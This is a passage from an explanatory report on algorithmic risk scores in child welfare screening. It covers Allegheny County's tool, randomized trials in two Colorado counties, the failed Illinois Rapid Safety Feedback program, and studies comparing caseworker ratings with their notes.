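The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the score acting alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not, and they describe the earlier comparison as purely theoretical because the tool was not designed to work without human supervision. Staff who used the tool produced a narrower gap than staff did before 2016, even though the score alone could have produced a wider one.

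| Black-white gap in screen-in rates, in percentage points | Cheng and colleagues | Stapleton and colleagues | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, threshold of 15 | 20.0 | 17.9 | Not estimated |
| Staff before the tool | 11.3 | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

The revised figures from Stapleton and colleagues nearly match those of Rittenhouse and colleagues after the launch, but not before it. In the revised data, the gap narrowed by less than one point. Stapleton and colleagues counted children from 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports from 2010. The published figures do not show which difference matters more, but the size of the tool's apparent benefit depends heavily on the starting point.

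The before-and-after comparison also assumes that, without the tool, screen-in rates for Black and white children would have followed similar trends. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent change in the gap before the launch. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who looked at a shorter period, found that screen-in rates had been falling faster for Black than for white children. The launch of the tool and its accompanying policies largely halted that decline. If the decline had continued, the gap might have narrowed without the tool.

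Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the launch did not coincide with other changes to screening. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several that did, including the fourth-report rule, the screeners' new role in making recommendations, and required home visits for children schooled at home or online. Any of these could have affected Black and white families differently.

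Rittenhouse and colleagues think the default for high scores caused much of the improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the tool's first years, when the calculation fault removed the label from most reports that should have had it. The gap among high-scoring reports did keep narrowing into 2019, after the repair, but the overall gap partly widened again.

The study has stronger evidence that the change did not come simply from investigating fewer Black children who needed help. The estimated gap between Black and white children with the same potential for later maltreatment fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. The researchers used removal within six months as the sign of maltreatment. Staff also closed fewer high-scoring reports about both Black and white children that ended in a removal within six months, but they investigated more high-scoring families whose children stayed at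 home.

The researchers also looked for an effect on removals, using reports of abuse as a comparison group because the law requires the county to investigate those whatever the score. Relative to that group, the racial gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half, though this estimate is less statistically certain than the one for screening.

In 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cited a draft of the study in which the screening gap among the highest-risk reports fell by 83 percent. In the published version, it fell by 65 percent.

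### The current defaults and how often supervisors override them

The county introduced the low-risk default in November 2018. At first it covered only about 4 percent of reports, but in October 2019 the county widened it to the scores and ages that it still covered in 2024. The high-risk default is harder to reject because a supervisor must explicitly approve closing a high-risk report, while staff need no such approval to investigate a low-risk one, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues.

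Published override rates for the high-risk default come mostly from the first version of the tool:

- The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an agreement rate of 61 percent for December 2016 to November 2018, so staff rejected the default in about 39 percent of the reports that carried it.
- Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors screened out 21 percent of children with the label between August 2016 and May 2018.

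The figures differ partly because Cheng and colleagues counted children and used corrected scores, so their total includes children whose reports never displayed the label. The county's figure probably better reflects what staff did when they saw the label. The county's 2024 summary gives no current rate.

Staff seem to have followed the high-risk default more under the second version of the model. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that they became substantially more likely to investigate children labeled high-risk. Meanwhile, the share of investigated children whose families the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. Staff may have been investigating more families who did not need help. But acceptance also fell after legally required abuse investigations, so other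 policy changes probably explain part of the drop.

Staff sometimes accept the default without believing the score. Participants told Kawakami and colleagues about monthly meetings at which an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the default. They knew of no official limit on overrides, but some felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. One supervisor said screeners sometimes asked whether they had to assign a report for investigation when they saw no safety concern, and that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

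Even a score without the label could have this effect. One screener said the tool had never changed any of their recommendations. The researchers then watched the same screener decide to close a report, see a high score and switch to recommending an investigation. Staff may therefore rely on the tool more than they report.

Supervisors also had reasons to resist high scores. Investigators complained when they received cases that seemed unnecessary, and supervisors found it hard to justify these cases because investigators do not see the score. One supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare investigators the work. An override may therefore reflect the office's workload as well as the facts of the case.

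The designers hoped that the written reasons required for overriding the high-risk default would also reveal mistaken scores. Many staff found the process tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When they did get a reply, it often explained why the score was right. Some stopped giving feedback, and staff told the researchers that they now discussed the tool's behavior less and disagreed with it less. This weakens one of the county's ways of finding faults, since screeners who have given up on feedback are unlikely to report strange scores.

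In its 2024 summary, the county promised screeners a training module on how the tool works and individual feedback on overrides that improve or weaken performance. It did not say how it would measure performance. If it uses a child's removal from home, it will judge screeners on an outcome that many of them are not trying to predict.

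## Two Colorado counties: randomized trials of giving teams a risk score

Allegheny County changed several rules when it launched its tool, so nobody can be sure how much of the later change in decisions came from the score. A randomized trial avoids this problem because chance decides which reports come with a score, so other changes at the agency should affect reports with and without scores about equally. Researchers have run such trials in two Colorado counties, using tools that some of Allegheny's developers helped build. In both trials, staff kept their usual access to case records, and only the score was new.

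*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the other trial, in Douglas County, near Denver. All three later joined the study *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed transcripts of the Douglas teams' meetings.

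### Larimer County: a summary of records that teams could already open

In Larimer, three or four teams met each weekday morning to review new reports. Each team had about five members, including at least one supervisor. One person looked up the family's child welfare history, criminal records and other files while another typed notes in a shared document. The team had to agree on whether to send an investigator, and teams sent one for about 30 percent of reports.

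Like Allegheny's, the tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past dealings with child welfare, and it did not use the allegation in the new report. Staff could look up nearly all of the same information themselves, so the score summarized the files but added little to them. Staff knew what kinds of data the tool used, but the tool did not show why a particular score was high or low.

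From November 2020 to March 2022, the trial randomly assigned households either to a group whose risk scores teams could see or to a comparison group for which the screen showed no score. A household kept its assignment if it was reported again. A team member read each new report aloud, and the team then checked the tool before finishing its discussion. The analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams recorded a score in 73 percent of the decisions for which they could see one, and they may have looked at others without recording them.

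Grimon and Mills's study belongs to a research program led by two of the tool's developers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, though Grimon and Mills did not build the tool themselves. The developers' research center also supplied the scores and the random assignments. A coding error at the center affected some assignments, so Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children whose original group the software had overwritten and adjusted for the number of siblings. The two groups were similar in family history, earlier hospital visits and other recorded facts.

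### Fewer signs of harm in hospital records

The researchers looked for harm in statewide hospital and emergency room records, which the agency had not created and the tool did not use. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report so that medical checks prompted by an investigation would not distort the results.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Estimated change with the score | p-value |
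|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers commonly look for a value below 0.05, and none of the six results meets that standard alone, including the 21 percent fall in injuries that Grimon and Mills emphasize. But all six estimates are reductions. Grimon and Mills also combined them into a "harm index" that gives each type equal weight, and it was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher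 for children whom the authorities removed from home during the trial than for other children.

Total hospital visits barely changed, so families in the score group had probably not just become less willing to seek care. The researchers found no clear effect on removals or further reports to the agency, though the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals.

Registering an analysis in advance makes it harder for researchers to pick the measure with the most striking result after seeing the data. The study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020) listed injuries and emergency visits before the trial began. The researchers added the detailed hospital outcomes in September 2022, about six months after the trial ended, while they were still waiting for the hospital records. They did not register a way of combining the outcomes, so they chose the harm index later. Other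 ways of combining them gave broadly similar results, but a simple count of separate visits fell by 13 percent with a p-value of 0.100.

The most dramatic result was also unregistered. Among children whose teams had no score, 1.5 percent fell into the worst one percent of the whole sample on the harm index. Access to the score reduced that share by about 60 percent, but the difference involves only about 20 children. The researchers also found a larger effect among children reported in the trial's first year, whose hospital records they could follow for longer. They acknowledge that they had not registered that comparison either.

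The estimates have changed since 2024. An abstract in the American Economic Association's conference program *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) reported a 32 percent fall in injuries, and also that staff who had the score were more likely to investigate low-scoring children and less likely to investigate high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills now attribute the odd pattern in investigations to 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that did not use the tool, and have removed those children from the analysis. The current results are better evidence of a modest benefit than of any exact percentage.

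### How a score could help without being followed

Access to the score did not change how many families the teams investigated or lead them to investigate more high-scoring children. The chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score, whether or not the team could see it. Grimon and Mills give two reasons why this does not necessarily mean that staff ignored the tool. Under the law, the new allegation often determines whether to investigate, and an investigation may add little if the agency has just completed one. Among children with the highest score, 30 percent had been through an investigation in the past year.

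The teams seem instead to have chosen different families within each range of scores. Children whose reports they closed had a later harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had access to the score. Random assignment meant the two groups faced similar dangers at the start, so this suggests that teams with the score were better at recognizing which children were safe. The p-value for this result was between 0.05 and 0.10. The evidence from investigated families is firmer. Investigators found an injury on about 6 percent of children when the team had no score and 11 percent when it did. Investigators did not have access to the tool, so the difference probably reflects which families were investigated rather than how thoroughly.

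The researchers searched the teams' notes for an explanation. They trained a language model to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tested whether the topics predicted which teams had access to the score. The prediction was only slightly better than chance, at about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that access to the score changed the teams' discussions only slightly.

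Because the topics were hard to interpret, the researchers then counted words. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059). They were also 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new," "prior" and "immediate," which the researchers treated as signs of attention to how a family's situation was changing (p = 0.039). The tool had no information about who had custody or what had just happened. If the researchers' reading of these words is right, the score saved staff some of the work of adding up a family's history and left them more time to compare that history with the new report.

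The reduction in harm was also concentrated in harder cases, where teams had recorded some uncertainty, talked for at least 15 minutes, or were discussing a child who had recently been to the hospital. This fits the idea that the score freed staff to think, but children in these groups also had more harm to prevent.

Word counts are indirect evidence of attention. In the registry, the researchers said they were particularly interested in words about the severity of the current allegation, such as signs of injury. The published categories are different, although one includes words for urgency. A note containing "prior" may also mean only that someone spent longer on the family's history, which the score summarizes.

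Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any number reminded staff to consider family history. Checking the tool is unlikely to explain the benefit by itself, because teams in the comparison group also checked it and wrote "No Score." A test with deliberately uninformative scores could show whether the benefit came from the information in the score or from the reminder, but it would mean misleading officials about real children.

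### What the score might have done on its own

The trial could not include a group of reports decided by the tool alone. State law requires an investigation of some allegations even if the family has no history, and it forbids one if the allegation would not count as maltreatment. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the results of a rule that would investigate the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated.

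They used the children whose teams had no score, and compared what the staff did with what the rule would have done:

| | Rule would investigate | Rule would close |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff investigated** | Use the child's recorded harm | Assume that closing the report would have caused no extra harm |
| **Staff closed** | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigation from the recorded harm | Use the child's recorded harm |

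Suppose staff closed a report that the rule would have selected for investigation, and the child's harm index later reached 0.8. If the researchers assume that an investigation lowers the index by 0.5, they estimate the child's harm under the rule at 0.3. The estimate cannot fall below the value for a child with no relevant hospital visits. Because the true benefit of an investigation is unknown, the researchers repeated the calculation for a range of assumed benefits.

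The top-right cell favors the rule, because some of those investigations presumably protected children. Even with this advantage, the rule did slightly worse than teams with the score, though the difference was not statistically significant. If an investigation had a very large benefit, the results were about equal. The abstract's claim that people and the tool together "would outperform" automation is stronger than this comparison supports. But since the rule only roughly matched the teams under generous assumptions, it is unlikely to do much better than them in practice.

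The researchers also asked whether a mandatory threshold, like the one Allegheny first used, would have caught children whom the teams missed. Without access to the score, teams closed some reports about children who scored 20 and later came to considerable harm. Those children's average harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. The corresponding figure for teams with access was about 0.1, though the p-value for the difference was 0.070. Staff who could see the score therefore seem to have found many of these children without a mandate. Under the score-only rule, staff would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than they did without the tool.

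### Why the findings for Black children are weak

Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score investigated Black children far more often than other children. Grimon and Mills put the gap at 60 percentage points in their text and 43 points in their main regression. The gap nearly disappeared among teams with the score. If this result held in a larger sample, it would be important evidence that a score can reduce unnecessary investigations of Black families.

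But the sample included only 170 Black children, less than 4 percent of the total. Dividing them by access to the score and by high or low risk left as few as 23 in a group, so a few families could change the result. The agency had no record of race for another 29 percent of children, whom the main analysis counted as white.

The result also depends on dividing the scores at the median. The reduction was not statistically significant in an analysis the researchers had registered, which used the full scale from 1 to 20. It also lost significance when they added information about race from hospital records. The estimated reduction in the difference in harm between Black children and others was even less certain (p = 0.546). The trial provides little evidence that the score worsened racial disparities, but it doesn't show with any confidence that the score reduced them.

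### Douglas County: a score that came after the discussion

The Douglas trial began in February 2019 and was to last a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* web page. The tool used 460 inputs from child welfare and public benefit records and, like Larimer's, predicted removal within two years. The Centre's *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes how the developers also compared the tool with records of serious incidents, including deaths and near-deaths, before the trial.

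Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman wanted to know whether access to the score changed decisions, the time they took, and later reports and foster care placements. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that access shortened the time spent on each report by about 5 percent. Staff with the score were also slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones, according to Eiermann and colleagues. The trial had too little statistical power to show whether children were better off, which Grimon and Mills attribute to the pandemic and the way the trial assigned families.

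The transcripts show in more detail how staff used the score. The researchers obtained usable recordings of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, only some of which came with a score. The staff knew they were being watched, and the tool was new, so they may have behaved differently later.

The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report, including about three on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and nearly three on an initial discussion. Teams with access to the score were supposed to look at it only after that discussion. Three minutes is too short to check 460 inputs against the files, though it may be enough to see that a family has a long history.

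Most teams had made up their minds before they saw the score, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision. Errors can therefore go unnoticed when a miscalculated score matches a mistaken decision. For example, if a failed query left a family's earlier reports out of the score and the team had also overlooked them, the low score would reassure the team instead of alerting it to the reports.

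Staff gave little attention to scores in the middle of the scale. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number," and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who were later removed from home, but staff discussed only the score. An error that moved a score from 8 to 12 would probably not have changed their decision, and they would have had little reason to investigate it.

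A high score changed the decision in only two of the recorded cases. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker returned to the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the agency was already looking into an earlier report about the child. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with closing it, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the earlier report. In both cases, the score led staff to reconsider information they already had.

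Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between a child's score and whether staff investigated (p = 0.72). They overstate how strongly this shows that scores rarely led staff to reconsider. The margin of error is wide enough that a score ten points higher could have raised the odds of an investigation by about 80 percent or lowered them by about 60 percent. Larimer's results also show that a score can affect which children a team investigates even when high-scoring children are no more likely to be chosen. The transcripts are better evidence that staff seldom changed their minds.

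### Disagreement and guesses about the inputs

When a score surprised them, staff usually explained what might be wrong with the tool and kept their decision. Some of their explanations were good reasons to depart from a correctly calculated score. One team thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight, while the new report was about a stepparent the child was temporarily living with. In other cases, staff closed high-scoring reports because the family was already working with a social worker.

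Staff based other explanations on guesses about the tool's inputs. They speculated that it gave special weight to alcohol abuse, sexual abuse or young children. They also assumed that it used parents' criminal records, which staff could read but the tool did not use. One worker expected a high score because of a parent's criminal history. Another thought a score was probably low because the only thing in the family's past was a charge for driving under the influence.

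This confusion makes errors harder to recognize. Suppose a father has several convictions but the family has never had contact with child welfare. A low score may be correct, but a worker who thinks the tool counts convictions could mistake it for an error. If the program attached a stranger's child welfare history to the same family and produced a score of 18, the worker could attribute the high score to the father's convictions and never look for the real cause.

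Douglas County staff had received three hours of training, which covered the types of data behind the score but not the technical details. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials. Their experience suggests that telling staff once what a tool uses may not be enough. Screeners in Allegheny also had to guess at the inputs, because the county withheld them on purpose.

One exchange shows how an error could pass unnoticed. A worker guessed that a score would be 8, but it was 15. A colleague asked about the family's history, heard that it was "not too bad," and somebody said they would stick with 8. The 15 may have been correct, but the computer could also have given a family with little history a high score by confusing two people. Eiermann and colleagues found that staff tended to respond to such surprises by speculating about the tool's limits rather than reviewing their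 decisions.

### Why the results may differ

The two trials asked similar questions but differed in ways that could affect the answers:

| | Larimer County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| When staff saw the score | After hearing the report, before finishing the discussion | After an initial discussion and assessment |
| What chance assigned | Households, which kept their assignment | Teams on a given day, so a family's access could change |
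| Main evidence | Hospital visits, investigations and discussion notes | Decisions, time spent, later agency contact and meeting transcripts |
| Effect on children | Some evidence of less harm | Too little data to tell |

The timing of a score may matter most for how staff use it. In Larimer, teams saw the score early enough that an unexpected one could still influence their discussion. In Douglas, teams saw it after they had formed a view, and people often defend a view they have already stated. Seeing the score late helps if it is wrong, because the team has already considered the case without it, but may also make staff less willing to learn from a score that is right. Neither trial compared early and late viewing in the same county, so this explanation is a guess.

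The method of assignment mainly affected what each trial could measure. In Douglas, a family without a score on the first report might have one on a later report, which blurs comparisons of what happened to children over the following months. Larimer's fixed assignments avoided this problem. In both counties, however, the same workers could handle reports with and without scores. If workers applied what they learned from using the tool to families without scores, the trials would understate its effect.

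Studies elsewhere have also reached different results. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large western county whose software could show a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports, had no clear effect on higher-risk ones, and mattered less over time. By contrast, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report on a randomized trial in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and the agency received fewer later reports of maltreatment. How staff respond to a score evidently depends on the office and the decision as well as the tool.

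### What the trials can show about access to records

Both Colorado trials compared staff who had records and a risk score with staff who had records alone, so they measured what the score adds for people who can already read the files. A direct test of access would also need a group that saw the score but could not open the files, and neither trial had one. The Larimer results may not apply to an agency that gives its staff a score without access to the files.

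The trials also provide little evidence about whether staff can detect wrong scores. Neither Grimon and Mills nor Eiermann and colleagues report rebuilding the scores from source records, so their results don't show which surprising scores were miscalculated. The accidental errors in Allegheny were more informative on this question, because researchers later had both the scores staff saw and the correct ones.

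Larimer does provide evidence that staff can have access to records without making good use of them. They could already open the files, but a summary of the same records apparently still helped. This suggests that staff with only minutes for each family had trouble finding or weighing what the files contained. If a correct score helps by directing attention, a wrong one could direct it away from the history that would expose the mistake.

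According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, staff in the Douglas trial relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources. One would expect this if records and calls help people judge when to disregard a score. But the trial did not vary the quality of that information at random, and reports with better information may have differed in other ways.

The original plan for Larimer included versions that could have tested more directly whether seeing a score's inputs leads staff to check the records or gives them a reason not to. According to the AEA RCT Registry, some teams would have seen which facts had raised or lowered a score, with or without the score. They would also have had a "sandbox" where they could change an input and see how the score changed, much like the feature one Allegheny screener wanted. The partner organization asked the researchers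 to drop these versions because they were not feasible.

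## When the source records are wrong or incomplete: Illinois and studies of case notes

Allegheny's miscalculated scores came from a program that misread accurate files, so a screener who opened a file could see what was missing from the score. In Illinois, the files themselves were faulty, so a caseworker who checked a score against the state's database could be relying on the same incomplete records that had distorted it.

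### Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) adopted a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback under George Sheldon, who became the department's director in 2015. The nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, ran the tool from Florida. It used the department's electronic files to give each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100. The department described the score as the child's risk of death or severe injury within two years.

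The *Chicago Tribune* obtained the department's tracking data under the state's public records laws. Miller's *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017) quotes the newspaper's main findings, which were that more than 4,100 children had a stated probability of 90 percent or more, and that 369, all under nine, had one of 100 percent.

Eckerd Connects did not dispute these counts, but replied that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analyzed over two years. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2019) gives a far larger share, stating that case managers received warnings of a probability above 90 percent in 25 to 50 percent of the cases analyzed. Even a quarter of 150,000 cases would be 37,500, about nine times the *Tribune*'s count. The inspector general may have meant a smaller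 group, such as families already receiving services, but the report gives no counts. The *Tribune*'s figure is better supported because it comes from the department's own data.

On either count, the percentages could not have been real probabilities. If they had been, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered a serious injury within two years. The inspector general reviews the deaths of children whose families had dealings with the department in the previous year. There were 108 such deaths in the year to June 2017 and 98 in the following year, from all causes, including illness. The 369 children with a score of 100 outnumber the deaths in both years combined. Serious injuries would add to the total, so the comparison is not exact, but anyone at the department could have made it without opening a file.

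Eckerd Connects explained that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or serious harm. A close match does not mean a high probability of harm, because many children who were never seriously hurt have similar histories. But the department's portal presented the scores as probabilities. One alert to a child care agency gave a family's two youngest children, aged one and four, a 99 percent probability of serious harm or death. *Flaws in stupid horrible algorithm revealed because it made numerical predictions* (2018), a blog post that quotes this alert from the *Tribune*, argues that the numbers at least made the problem obvious, and that a vague label such as "high risk" would have hidden it. Allegheny's screens show a label of this kind in place of the highest scores.

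### Missing links and deleted reports

Several errors in the Illinois records would have made a child look safer than she was. The Associated Press (2017), summarizing the *Tribune*'s investigation, reported data entry errors and a failure to link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or other adults in the same home. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) adds that regulations forced the department to erase allegations it had judged "unfounded."

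The *Tribune* found that Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old girl who died in April 2017, had not received a high-risk score. The inspector general's 2019 report does not name her but describes a case with the same details. The family had been through 11 child protection investigations in two years. Other people, some with children, lived in the home on and off, and investigations involved them too. Many of these investigations were not linked in the state's database, and many did not list everyone in the household.

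A program that counted only the linked investigations would have missed part of this history. That may explain why the score was not high, but nobody has published the inputs or recalculated the score with complete records. The broken links would also have misled a colleague who looked up the family in the database. The family's own caseworker knew more because she visited regularly, and she had written down her concern that other people were living there without permission. Even so, she reported no immediate danger when she visited the day before the girl went missing, and neither did an investigator who came on the day itself.

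The inspector general recommended that managers review any family with three or more investigations in a year. The department replied that it already had alerts for repeated reports. It had also added a way to search by address, and had changed its numbering so that the count of a family's investigations continued even after it erased the record of one. The new numbering shows that an erased investigation took place, but not what the caller alleged.

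Unfounded reports can matter for safety, but keeping all of them would preserve false accusations, which a model could count against a family for years. One family in the inspector general's report had six unfounded investigations between May 2015 and March 2018, and the department had since erased all six. The inspector general classed 37 of the 98 deaths in the year to June 2018 as following an unfounded investigation. Only four of those 37 were homicides, and the rest were accidents, natural deaths or deaths of undetermined cause.

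Eckerd Connects blamed the results on errors in the department's data. Missing history could plausibly explain why some children's scores were too low, but it does much less to explain why thousands of children scored above 90. False or misfiled records may have raised some scores, but the claim that a score of 99 meant a 99 percent chance of harm would have been wrong even with perfect files.

The records remained a problem after the tool was no longer in use. In a 2022 audit, the Illinois Auditor General found the department's system of record too unreliable to check whether children had received their vaccinations. The department then produced paper medical records, which showed that only nine flu vaccinations were missing. The auditors could correct the database because a clinic had recorded the same event separately. Many entries in a child welfare file, such as a worker's impression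 of a home, have no second record.

### What caseworkers could do with an alert

Eckerd Connects said it had intended the scores for experienced staff trained on its model, who would review the case file and then work with the caseworker. In Illinois, the alerts went directly to caseworkers who had not been trained on the model. Many of them worked for private agencies that the state paid to supervise "intact families," whose children stay at home while the family receives help.

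These workers could do little about a score of 99, whether or not they believed it. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018) explains that the agencies' contracts did not let them refuse a case. The department offered no extra money for families with the highest scores, and after the first month its contract paid for only one visit a month. The inspector general thought such a score should have raised the question of whether to take the case to court or provide more services.

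Staff also had little time to look for errors. Some investigators and intact-family workers had caseloads 50 to 100 percent above the prescribed limit. According to the 2019 report, an investigator with 12 cases had about nine hours per case to find and read the records, visit the home, interview several people, travel and write up the case. Some offices rewarded speed, and one offered a $100 gift card to the investigator who closed the most cases in a month.

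Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, ended the program in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much," but she kept Eckerd's training in case analysis. *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (Sunshine State News, 2017) reports that 15 employees and three supervisors went on using this training to review about 2,700 intact-family cases and identify those at highest risk. These reviewers had time set aside to read files, unlike the caseworkers who had received the alerts. They would still have depended on the same database unless they also spoke to the people who had visited the families.

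### When a worker's ratings and notes disagree

A child welfare file usually contains a form on which a worker rates the family on a list of risk factors, along with notes by the same worker in her own words. Ratings are easier to feed into a model because they are already numbers, so a score can leave out whatever appears only in the notes.

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares the two accounts in 2,000 cases from Washington State, where workers had filled in a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model. More than 30 states have adopted the form, and developers have since built it into more complex algorithms. Workers used it to rate risk from 0 (none) to 5 (high). An overall rating of 3 or more led to a full investigation with face-to-face interviews. If the rating was lower, workers could check past reports and make some inquiries without having to see the child.

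Earlier researchers had read the notes in these cases and turned the risks they described into numbers. The study matched those numbers with the ratings for 11 factors that appeared in both and looked for two kinds of conflict. The notes might describe a risk that the form rated as "no risk," or they might say there was no risk where the form gave a rating of 3 or more. These are some of the results:

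| Risk factor | Notes described a risk, form said "no risk" | Notes said no risk, form gave 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home environment | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic stress or hardship | 27.2% | Not given |
| Lack of basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Caregiver does not recognize the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect itself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

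The percentages in the middle column are shares of the cases in which the notes described that risk. So in almost a third of the cases where a worker had written about an unsafe home, the form recorded no such risk. A model that used only the ratings would have treated those homes as safe. Someone would have had to read the notes to find the conflict, because recomputing the score from the form would not have revealed it.

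The notes may have been wrong, since nobody independently inspected these homes. The worker may also have filled in the form and written the notes at different times, and the family's situation may have changed in between. The form and the notes can also cover different things. A worker might record on the form that sexual abuse took place but write in the notes that the child is no longer in danger, because a parent has acted to protect her. Similarly, the figure for children unable to protect themselves may be high because a worker could give any baby a high rating on that item while describing a safe home. Matching the categories also depended on a researcher's judgment, and the study gives percentages without the number of cases behind each one.

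The same study found that a parent's "cooperation with agency" was among the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. Each additional point on that item raised the odds of a higher overall rating by about 52 percent. Parents who refuse help may well pose a greater danger, but the same worker rates both cooperation and overall risk, so a poor relationship with a parent could raise both ratings. The worker's notes might explain why the relationship was poor, but only from the worker's point of view.

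### Predicting which families would reunite

Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested whether ratings or caseworkers' notes could predict if children would return to their parents, rather than whether the two agreed about a family. They studied 277 families who had left a program at a Midwestern agency between November 2018 and March 2022. The ratings came from two widely used forms, one where parents rate their own attitudes to raising children and one where caseworkers rate how well the family functions. The researchers used software to sort the notes into 19 topics, then trained 14 models on different combinations of ratings and topics.

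The best model that used only ratings was right 86.4 percent of the time. The researchers' baseline for random guessing assumed that about 80 percent of children went home, so a model that predicted reunification for every child would have been right about 80 percent of the time. The ratings model identified only 16.7 percent of the cases in which children did not return to their parents, while the best model based on notes identified 35.7 percent. Guessing at random with the assumed 80 percent rate would have identified 20 percent of these cases, and a coin toss would have identified half, though with many false alarms.

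The advantage of the notes is uncertain. The ratings model used 145 families and the notes model used 277. If about a fifth of each group did not reunite, the comparison depends on roughly 29 such families for the ratings and 55 for the notes, or fewer if the researchers tested the models on only some of them. Moon and colleagues conclude that neither source predicts these outcomes well. They value the notes mainly for explaining the relationships and events behind a decision, and acknowledge that notes present the writer's point of view.

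The study also shows why ratings go missing. Some parents refused to fill in the forms, and others were in the hospital, in jail or out of state. In other cases, the worker decided the family's needs were too low to require an assessment. A blank form could therefore belong to a family in crisis or to one that was doing well, and a program that replaced every blank with the same number would treat them alike.

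### Whether workers adjust the inputs

A worker who enters the ratings can change the score without overriding it. The comparisons in Washington and the Midwest did not measure how often this happens. A worker might enter a "no risk" rating next to a worrying note to get the case closed, out of haste, or because the family's situation had changed.

Field studies provide better evidence that some workers do it. Moon and colleagues, reviewing earlier research that includes the interviews in Allegheny, write that caseworkers have gamed models or tried to guess how inputs affected scores to serve their clients better. None of this evidence shows how often it happens. An agency could estimate that by logging every change to a rating and checking how many came just after the worker saw the score.

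For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a child welfare agency where caseworkers collected information about families and entered it into several algorithms. When the tools worked badly, staff had to do what the researchers call "repair work", restoring the procedures and decisions that the tools had disrupted, on top of their usual duties. Saxena and Guha also found that faults in the tools made decisions less consistent. The study is an ethnography, so it can describe how this happened but cannot measure how many ratings were wrong.

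Repair work can hide faults from an auditor. If a worker knows that a tool misjudges a certain kind of family and enters a higher rating to compensate, the final score may be more sensible, but the file now contains a rating she does not believe. Another worker may take that rating at face value, and developers may later use it to train a new model.

Saxena and Guha describe one simple tool that did lead to better outcomes for families. It helped caseworkers consider the effects of trauma when making decisions. The agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly, so the software alone cannot account for its success.

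### Notes written by AI

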